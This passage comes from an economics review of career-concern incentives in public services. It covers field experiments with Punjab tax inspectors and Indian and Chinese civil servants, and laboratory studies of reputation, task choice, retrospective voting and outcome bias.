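Many governments tie pay and promotion to seniority, but managers can still decide where people work. In the property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan, about a third of inspectors move to a different area each year. The reasons for these moves are often unclear, and political influence plays a part. In a two-year experiment with 525 inspectors, *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) tested whether letting inspectors choose their area could serve as a reward.

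The researchers formed groups of about ten inspectors within the same metropolitan area, so that nobody would have to move house. In randomly chosen groups, the department ranked the inspectors at the end of the year. It ranked them by growth in the tax they collected in some groups, and by growth in the tax they assessed in others. The top inspector could have any area in the group, the next could choose from those left, and so on. Inspectors listed their preferences in advance and had no reason to lie, because a false list could only get them an area they liked less.

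Let u_j be the value of area j to an inspector, y the measured growth and c(e) the cost of effort. The inspector works up to the point where

Σ_j u_j · ∂Pr(j)/∂y = c′(e).

The left side adds up the value of each area multiplied by the change in the chance of getting it. Suppose a little more work raises an inspector's chance of coming first instead of second by ten percentage points, and the inspector values their favourite area at 5 more than the next best. The extra work is worth 0.5 if the closest rival wants the same area, but nothing if nobody else wants it, because the inspector will get it anyway. About half of the inspectors liked their current area best, so some had much more to work for than others.

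The scheme raised revenue by about 5% in its first year. Among inspectors who joined in the second year, it raised revenue by almost 10%, although this figure is based on only about 50 areas. Bonuses in an earlier experiment in the same department raised revenue by about 10% on average, and by 14% under the most successful type, but they nearly doubled the wages of tax staff, while the choice of areas added nothing to the wage bill.

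Inspectors find and assess properties, so they have some discretion over how the tax works in practice, although they do not set it. Ranking them by the tax they collected is an outcome-based rule, because collections also depend on the area and on whether owners pay. Ranking them by the tax they assessed rewards something closer to their own work. The estimated gain in revenue was larger when the ranking used tax collected, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

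Inspectors also had to believe that the department would keep its promise. The department therefore reassigned two extra groups at the start, using the previous year's results, to show the others that it would follow the ranking. The principal in Liu's model decides only once and has no chance to build trust this way.

Two years in the scheme clearly did not double the gain from one. In the second year, inspectors who had been in the scheme only in the first year still collected about 12% more than those who had never been in it. Those in it for the first time collected about 8% more, and those in it for both years about 4% more. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the three groups with confidence. Inspectors who took part twice may have learned who would compete for which area, known too little about their new areas to improve them quickly, or been discouraged to find that the post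 they had just earned was at risk again. Khan and colleagues recommend using such a scheme only occasionally.

The researchers' test of which inspectors responded most gives the theory modest support. They used inspectors' preferences and past results to predict who had the strongest incentives under the scheme. When they assumed that inspectors could predict one another's results but didn't know one another's preferences, the inspectors with the strongest predicted incentives did respond more. Under three other assumptions about what inspectors knew, the relationship was not statistically significant.

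A principal who offers this reward also gives up some control over who works where. In Punjab, this did no obvious harm because the best inspectors tended to choose areas with a larger tax base. If a school system let its best teachers choose where to work, they might leave the schools that needed them most.

### Officers who will retire too soon

The Indian Administrative Service is India's elite civil service. Its officers run government departments and state-owned companies, and they advance mainly by length of service. The top pay grade requires at least 30 years of service and pays about 25% more than the grade below. An officer's final grade also determines their pension. Until 1998 officers retired at 58, so someone who joined at 29 would leave after 29 years without qualifying for the top grade. When the government raised the retirement age to 60, the same person could serve for 31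 years, long enough to qualify.

*The Glittering Prizes* (Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to study how much the prospect of reaching the top matters. In its model, as under an outcome-based rule, effort rises with the value of promotion. It also rises with π, the amount each extra unit of output adds to the chance of promotion. For someone who will retire too soon to reach the top, π is zero, so they have no career reason to work. A higher retirement age makes π positive without changing how the government judges performance.

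Senior civil servants have no share price by which to judge their performance, so the researchers asked other civil servants, politicians, business leaders, journalists and heads of civil society groups to rate officers they knew of on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2012 and 2013 they collected almost 18,000 ratings of effectiveness, covering 1,472 officers in 14 states.

Among officers who joined before the reform, those who joined at 30 received ratings about 3% lower than those who joined at 22. This gap did not appear among officers who joined after the reform. The reform opened the way to the top grade for officers who had joined at 28 or 29. Their effectiveness ratings then rose by 0.34 points relative to those of officers who had joined younger, which is about a third of the usual spread between ratings.

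People who joined at 30 or older still could not reach the top grade after the reform, so their rating should not have changed if career prospects explain the improvement. Their estimated gain is 0.24 points, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with both no gain and a gain as large as that of the 28- and 29-year-olds. The estimated improvement in honesty was larger in the older group. The results by age therefore support the career explanation less clearly than the overall result does.

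Another weakness is that all the ratings date from more than ten years after the reform, when every serving officer had the later retirement age. The comparison is therefore between people who joined before and after 1998, and the reform could have changed which older candidates applied as well as how hard they worked. To separate these effects, the researchers tracked suspensions among officers who had all joined before 1998. Late entrants had been suspended more often, and the difference shrank after the reform. But the estimates are noisy because only about 1% of officers are under suspension in a given year. A suspension also doesn't always indicate poor work, since politicians sometimes suspend officers for refusing to go along with corruption.

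A further test compares officers who joined at the same age. The service allocates new officers to states almost at random, so some officers have more younger colleagues, who will still be competing for the top jobs when the officer retires. Each younger colleague lowered an officer's effectiveness rating by about 0.04 points, and this effect too was weaker for those who joined after the reform. Age at entry cannot explain the difference, though younger colleagues could also affect an officer's work in other ways.

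These officers resemble Liu's official more than the other three groups do, because the most senior of them help make policy as well as carry it out. Early promotions depend almost entirely on length of service, while those near the top also involve a performance review. The study does not show whether this review rewards good decisions, hard work or successful results. The ratings don't distinguish between these either, since any of the three might make an officer seem effective.

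### Work that only looks good

A worker who wants promotion may try to improve the measure of performance instead of the performance itself. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian include this problem in the model of career concerns in their 2008 paper *Incentives in Markets, Firms, and Governments*. Workers in the model can put in useful effort, or signalling effort that makes results look better without creating anything of value. In one application, a teacher can help pupils understand a subject or drill them for the test, and both may raise the scores on which the teacher's reputation depends.

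A simplified version shows why a strong incentive can be a bad one. Suppose that useful effort and signalling effort each raise the measured result by one unit per unit of effort, but only useful effort has any value. Each kind places a burden on the worker equal to half the square of its amount. If the worker's career prospects improve by 1 for every unit of measured result, the worker puts in one unit of each kind. The useful effort produces 1, but the total burden is also 1, so the net benefit is zero. If the incentive is half as strong, the worker puts in half a unit of each, which produces 0.5 with a total burden of 0.25. The net benefit is then 0.25, compared with zero under either the strong incentive or no incentive.

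In general, if each unit of signalling raises the measured result by s, the best strength for the incentive is 1/(1 + s²), so the incentive should be weaker when signalling improves the measure more easily.

Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian argue that competing employers cannot keep the incentive this weak, because each gains by paying for apparent talent. A firm can weaken it by putting people in teams, where outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, but its owners will be tempted to strengthen it again to raise profits. A government may find it easier to keep the incentive weak. India's seniority rules may therefore have a purpose, and Bertrand and colleagues say they also protect civil servants from favouritism. The experiments in Sierra Leone and Pakistan strengthened incentives in the kind of organisation where the model suggests weak ones may be useful.

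According to *Promotion incentives in the public sector* (2015), performance pay for teachers has generally raised the test scores it rewarded, but some teachers have gamed the schemes.

In Sierra Leone, the researchers checked whether health workers gamed the scheme by rushing visits, concentrating on easy routine visits, or favoring families who lived nearby. Visits became longer, most other kinds of visit also increased, and the choice of households did not change. The figures came from households, so workers could not simply report visits they had not made. Deserranno and colleagues warn that government records often rely on inflated reports by staff, so a cheaper version of the scheme might be easier to cheat. More and longer visits also do not prove that patients became healthier.

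Tax revenue is harder to fake, but an inspector might overcharge owners or collect next year's tax early. In the earlier experiment with bonuses, the extra money came mainly from adding properties to the tax register and correcting assessments that were too low, which is evidence against overcharging. Inspectors in the later scheme also raised revenue mainly by increasing the tax base. Early collection would have left less to collect afterwards, but revenue stayed high in the year after inspectors left the scheme.

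The Indian ratings offer less protection against officers who court journalists and politicians, because these officers might impress the people who later fill in the survey. Bertrand and colleagues compared ratings given by the same person and allowed for whether that person knew the officer directly or through the media. This reduces bias among the raters but would not identify an officer who was good at impressing all of them.

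The Chinese experiment in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) tested whether public servants aim their work at the person who evaluates them. It followed 3,785 college graduates on two-year contracts in 788 rural townships, most of whom wanted a permanent government job. They worked as clerks, teachers and nurses and had little say over policy. Each had two supervisors, a Party leader and an administrative leader, one of whom would write an evaluation that helped decide whether the graduate could stay. The researchers chose the evaluator at random. They told some graduates at the start of the year which supervisor it would be and others only at the end, while the supervisors themselves did not know.

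Suppose a graduate has two supervisors, one of whom will evaluate the graduate for a permanent job. An hour on a task that only the evaluator values raises the graduate's chance of getting the job by 3 percentage points. An hour on a task that only the other supervisor values doesn't raise it, and an hour on work that both value raises it by 2 points. A graduate who knows which supervisor is the evaluator will choose that supervisor's task. If the graduate doesn't know, and each supervisor is equally likely to be the evaluator, an hour on either one's own task raises the chance by only 1.5 points on average, so the graduate will choose the work that both value.

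When graduates knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them significantly higher than the other did. They also put more effort into tasks the evaluator had assigned, and their work improved more in the areas the evaluator cared about. When they did not know, the ratings showed no such gap, and the graduates performed better on a range of measures.

The reward depended on a supervisor's opinion, which could reflect effort, results or flattery. De Janvry and colleagues find clear evidence that graduates shifted their work towards the evaluator's priorities, but only suggestive evidence of personal favours, which the researchers could not observe directly. Because both groups competed for the same permanent jobs, the experiment shows how career concerns direct effort but does not measure how much effort they create.

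Hiding which of the two Chinese supervisors was the evaluator only stopped the graduates from aiming at one person's opinion. Both supervisors could still watch the work. By contrast, Liu proposes hiding the details of implementation, and the teams in Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian's model make all individual effort less visible. If the same showy work had impressed both supervisors, hiding the evaluator would have given the graduates no reason to stop doing it.

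## Laboratory tests of reputation, effort and evaluation

In the field studies, researchers could count household visits or tax receipts, but they didn't know exactly how able each worker was or what the evaluators believed. In a laboratory, they can assign ability at random, record every choice of effort and ask evaluators what they think. The drawback is that participants' careers last only a few minutes and earn them only a few euros.

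### Two labour markets with opposite results

In *Career concerns incentives*, Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009) tested the central mechanism of Holmström's model on 84 students in Bonn and London. Each group of three managers and four firms played twelve rounds. At the start of a round, the computer gave each manager an ability between 0 and 19, with every value equally likely, but did not reveal it to the manager. The manager then chose an effort between 0 and 19. Firms saw the sum of ability and effort and competed for the manager by offering wages. The firm that hired the manager earned the manager's ability minus the wage. Effort was worth nothing to the firm, so a manager's only reason to exert it was to look more able.

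In half of the groups, firms saw only the result. In the other half, they also saw the manager's ability and could work out the effort, so effort could not raise the wage and the predicted effort was zero. When ability is hidden, the main prediction is an effort of 12. Firms should estimate ability by subtracting the effort they expect from the result, so each extra unit of effort adds one unit to the wage. The manager should stop at 12 because the thirteenth unit would cost 1.10, while the twelfth costs 0.91. Lower efforts are also possible in equilibrium, depending on how firms interpret unexpected results.

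Managers made an average effort of 6.96 when their ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was revealed, and effort was higher with hidden ability in every round. Reputation made people work, but the gap was less than a quarter of what was predicted. This was partly because effort cannot go below zero, so any mistake by managers whose ability was revealed raised their average. Their effort fell to about 3 by the end. They learned slowly because mistakes cost them little money. They made a needless effort 129 times but lost money in only 11 of those rounds.

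Differences in managers' effort can explain the shortfall from 12, because firms could not tell how much to subtract from a given result. Ability had a variance of about 33 and effort one of about 24, so the best simple estimate attributes 58% of an extra unit of output to ability. The sixth unit of effort cost 0.53 and the seventh 0.59, so a manager facing firms that reasoned this way should have stopped at 6. The firms were slightly more cautious, and their two highest offers rose by 0.47 for each unit of effort, which made 5 the best choice. The variation in effort acted as noise, which weakens career concerns in Holmström's model.

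After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked firms what ability they would expect from a manager with each possible result. On average, the answers were close to managers' real abilities. But the most optimistic firm tended to make the highest offer, and often paid too much. Firms lost money on 77% of accepted offers in the first six rounds and 36% in the last six. Employers in the model make the right deduction from the start, but these firms had to learn it by losing money.

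The stakes were very small, with one unit worth five cents or five pence. A manager who chose an effort of 12 instead of 5 lost only about 9 cents on average, because higher wage offers made up for most of the extra cost. People may think harder about a real career, though they also get far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

The design closely follows that of *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (Irlenbusch and Sliwka, 2003), an experiment with 112 students at the University of Erfurt that had the opposite result. The earlier experiment used the same range of abilities and efforts, but managers worked for two periods in each round, with the same ability in both. Firms made wage offers before each period, and the firm that hired a manager received the manager's effort as well as ability. Theory predicts an effort of 12 in the first period when ability is hidden, and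 no effort in any other case.

| Average effort | Ability hidden | Ability revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Main prediction, where a later wage is at stake | 12 | 0 |
| Koch and colleagues | 6.96 | 4.17 |
| Irlenbusch and Sliwka, first period | 3.54 | 5.60 |
| Irlenbusch and Sliwka, second period (prediction: 0) | 2.52 | 3.14 |

Revealing ability raised first-period effort here instead of lowering it. The difference is significant only at the 10% level and is based on just 13 groups because computer problems spoiled some of the data.

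The most likely reason is that firms now took a manager's visible hard work in the first period as a sign that he or she would work hard again, and were willing to pay for that. When ability was revealed, each unit of first-period effort was associated with a second-period wage 0.32 higher, compared with 0.02 in the later experiment. Effort rose with the wage at about the same rate in both treatments, which is evidence against another explanation Irlenbusch and Sliwka considered, that managers repaid generous wages more readily when firms could see what they did. Managers whose ability was revealed worked harder whatever the wage, as they would if they were building a reputation.

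Letting an employer see effort can strengthen the incentive to work if effort is a sign of something the employer wants in future. Liu's congruent official has this incentive under full observation, since hard work on a reform proves that the official wants it. In the experiment by Koch and colleagues, effort revealed nothing that a firm would pay for.

This account does not explain why, when ability was hidden, managers in Erfurt made only half as much effort as those in Bonn and London. The Erfurt managers could gain by looking willing as well as able, whereas the others could gain only by looking able. Koch and colleagues suggest that the Erfurt groups may have settled on an equilibrium with low effort. Neither experiment varied the visibility of effort alone, because in both, employers learned about effort by learning about ability.

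### Reputation and the choice of task

Managers in these labour markets had no policy to choose, but agents in Katok and Siemsen's *Why Genius Leads to Adversity* (2011) made a choice that affected their chance of success. Half of the 192 participants, recruited in Cologne, were principals and half were agents. Agents knew whether they were able or less able, and in each of 48 rounds they chose an easy or a hard task. The computer then determined whether they succeeded, with odds that depended on the agent's type and the task.

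The principal saw the result and the odds for the chosen task, but not the task the agent had turned down. The principal then set the agent's pay, P, between 0 and 1. The principal earned P − P²/2 if the agent was able and lost P²/2 if not. A principal who thinks the agent is able with probability q can expect to earn qP − P²/2, which is highest when P = q, so the agent's pay matched the agent's reputation.

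In one pair of tasks, an able agent succeeded 94% of the time at the easy task and 69% at the hard one, while a less able agent succeeded 72% and 30% of the time. If principals update correctly, an able agent can expect a reputation of 54.3% from the easy task and 57.6% from the hard one, because success at a hard task is better evidence of ability. Choosing the hard task raises an able agent's expected reputation by about three percentage points but lowers the organisation's chance of success by 25. It lowers the expected reputation of a less able agent, who should choose the easy task, from 45.7% to 42.4%.

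In a comparison group, principals paid for the expected chance of success instead of ability. The table shows how often agents succeeded in each case.

| What the agent's pay depended on | Able agents | Less able agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success of the task | 89% | 58% |
| Reputation | 83% | 44% |
| Reputation, plus a bonus for success | 83% | 53% |
| Reputation, with both tasks visible to the principal | 82% | 52% |

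Concern for reputation made both types of agents choose hard tasks more often, and agents became slightly more likely to choose them as the session went on. For less able agents, paying for results recovered nine of the fourteen points lost to concern for reputation. Letting the principal see both tasks helped almost as much.

Reputation as the model defines it explains only part of this behaviour. Less able agents chose the hard task 22% of the time in the six pairs where it lowered their expected reputation the most. In the other six pairs they chose it 36% of the time, although it never raised their expected reputation by more than half a percentage point. In one of these pairs, choosing the hard task cut the chance of success from 56% to 13%. These agents seem to have overestimated how impressive a hard task would look, or how well it would excuse a failure. Real officials might make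 the same mistake, which a model of fully rational careerists would not predict.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Liu's model, in which an official chooses a policy and then has to make it succeed. But the agents in Cologne could not affect the result once they had chosen, so the bonus could improve only their choices, not their work. The followers in Sloof and von Siemens's experiment chose their effort but had no career reward at stake. A direct test of Liu's model would need to let agents choose their effort after choosing a task, and then have a principal decide whether to keep them.

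### Voters who judge the past

Liu's principal drops an outcome-based rule when the result is uninformative about the official's type. Experiments can test whether real evaluators do the same. Woon (2012), in *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting*, used a laboratory experiment to ask whether voters would focus on selecting good politicians or punishing bad performance. Voters who look ahead and are unsure what their politicians are like should use past performance only to judge who will do better in future. Politicians then have little to fear from a bad record that does not reflect on them, so the threat of punishment is not credible. Contrary to this prediction, Woon's voters tended to judge incumbents on past performance itself.

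Such voters can make an outcome-based rule credible where a strict Bayesian cannot. When officials are unsure whether a reform is sound, a Bayesian principal may have good reason to keep an official who has failed. Voters who punish failure would dismiss that official. Their threat therefore disciplines officials, but carrying it out replaces a promising official with an average one, which loses some of the benefit of sorting.

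Voters may look back because they want to repay good or bad treatment. Blumenthal and Nunnari (2026), in *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability*, add this motive to a model of career concerns. The voter keeps an incumbent if

(estimated ability) + η(a − a_f)B ≥ (average ability of a challenger),

where a is the incumbent's effort, a_f is the effort that the voter considers fair, B is the value of office and η measures how strongly the voter reciprocates. If the voter cannot see the effort, a is the effort the voter expects.

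Suppose that η is 0.2 and B is 2. If effort is visible, each extra unit counts in the incumbent's favour as much as 0.4 units of ability. If effort is hidden, an extra unit raises the result, and the voter attributes part of the increase to ability. That part is one half if ability and luck have equal variance, so hiding effort gives the stronger incentive. It is only one fifth if luck has four times the variance of ability, and showing effort is then better. In general, showing effort increases it if and only if

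ηB > σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²),

where σ_θ² is the variance of ability and σ_ε² the variance of luck.

The condition fits both labour-market experiments, although the model is about elections. Firms in Bonn and London had no reason to be grateful for effort, which did not benefit them, so η would be close to zero and making effort visible should reduce effort. In Erfurt, effort did benefit the firm. Blumenthal and Nunnari also find that making office more valuable can reduce effort. The voter's reward or punishment grows with the value of office, and if it becomes large enough to settle most elections, a little more effort hardly affects the result.

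But voters might also judge incumbents on past results because that is easier than working out what those results imply about the future. Such voters would punish failure even when they could see that the incumbent had worked hard, while reciprocal voters would forgive it. A threat to punish hard-working officials who fail would therefore be credible only if it came from voters who take this simpler approach.

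Woon (2014) later tested the case in which voters cannot see results at all, where Maskin and Tirole expect politicians to pander. Voters gave politicians only a weak reason to pander, and most politicians did not act on it. The results were similar when the instructions described the game as an economic problem, but not when they described it abstractly. This difference is a reason for caution about the two labour-market experiments, whose instructions referred to effort only as a "number".

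### Evaluators swayed by luck

In *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) gave principals perfect information about agents' effort, so the result added no information about how hard an agent had worked. Luck still affected the principals' judgements, which psychologists and economists call outcome bias.

Outcome bias could restore part of the incentive that Liu's official loses under full observation. Without the bias, a higher chance of success would not help the official's career. If a principal keeps every official who visibly works hard and succeeds, but dismisses one in five of those who visibly work hard and fail, a higher chance of success helps a fifth as much as it would if every failure led to dismissal.

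The same bias does harm if the principal would otherwise have rewarded effort accurately, because part of the reward now depends on luck. Brownback and Kuhn find that the bias weakens the incentive to work. They tried two remedies without success. Principals who could avoid learning about luck did not do so, and having an independent third party judge the agents did not remove the bias. When agents controlled the information, they used the principals' bias to reduce their own punishment. An official who reports on a failed reform could do the same.

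Outcome bias can also distort the decision itself. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents choose between two lotteries for a principal, who sees the choice and both payoffs before deciding on a bonus. For example, the payoffs could depend on a spin of a wheel numbered from 1 to 10. Lottery A pays the number that comes up. Lottery B pays one more than that number, except that it pays nothing on a 10. Their possible payoffs are the same apart from the lowest, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A is the better lottery. But B pays more than A on nine of the ten numbers. A principal who gives a bonus whenever the chosen lottery beats the other will therefore reward B nine times as often as A. Loewenfeld predicts that outcome bias can lead principals to encourage the choice they like less. A reform that usually does slightly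 better than the status quo but occasionally fails disastrously would be tempting for the same reason.

Evaluators who reward results may also interpret the same result differently depending on who achieved it. In the laboratory study *Strategic Discrimination in Hierarchies* (Duell and Landa 2019), principals who rewarded outcomes more readily attributed a good result to effort when the agent belonged to their own group. Principals whose rewards did not depend on outcomes showed no such bias. An agent from another group who expects less credit for success has less reason to make an effort.

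Group identity can still influence behavior when effort is visible. In Duell and Landa's *Social Identity and Electoral Accountability*, voters could see how much effort their representatives made. Introducing group identities led voters to give effort more weight when deciding whom to re-elect, but representatives who shared the voters' identity tended to make less effort.

Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) compared two errors of evaluation, rewarding agents who don't deserve it and failing to reward those who do. Failing to reward deserving agents reduced effort significantly more, as the researchers had predicted for people who feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. This favours some leniency towards failure when results are noisy. Under Liu's outcome-based rule, officials lose their posts for rightly keeping the status quo. If they regard that as an undeserved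 punishment, they may put less effort into reforms than the model predicts.
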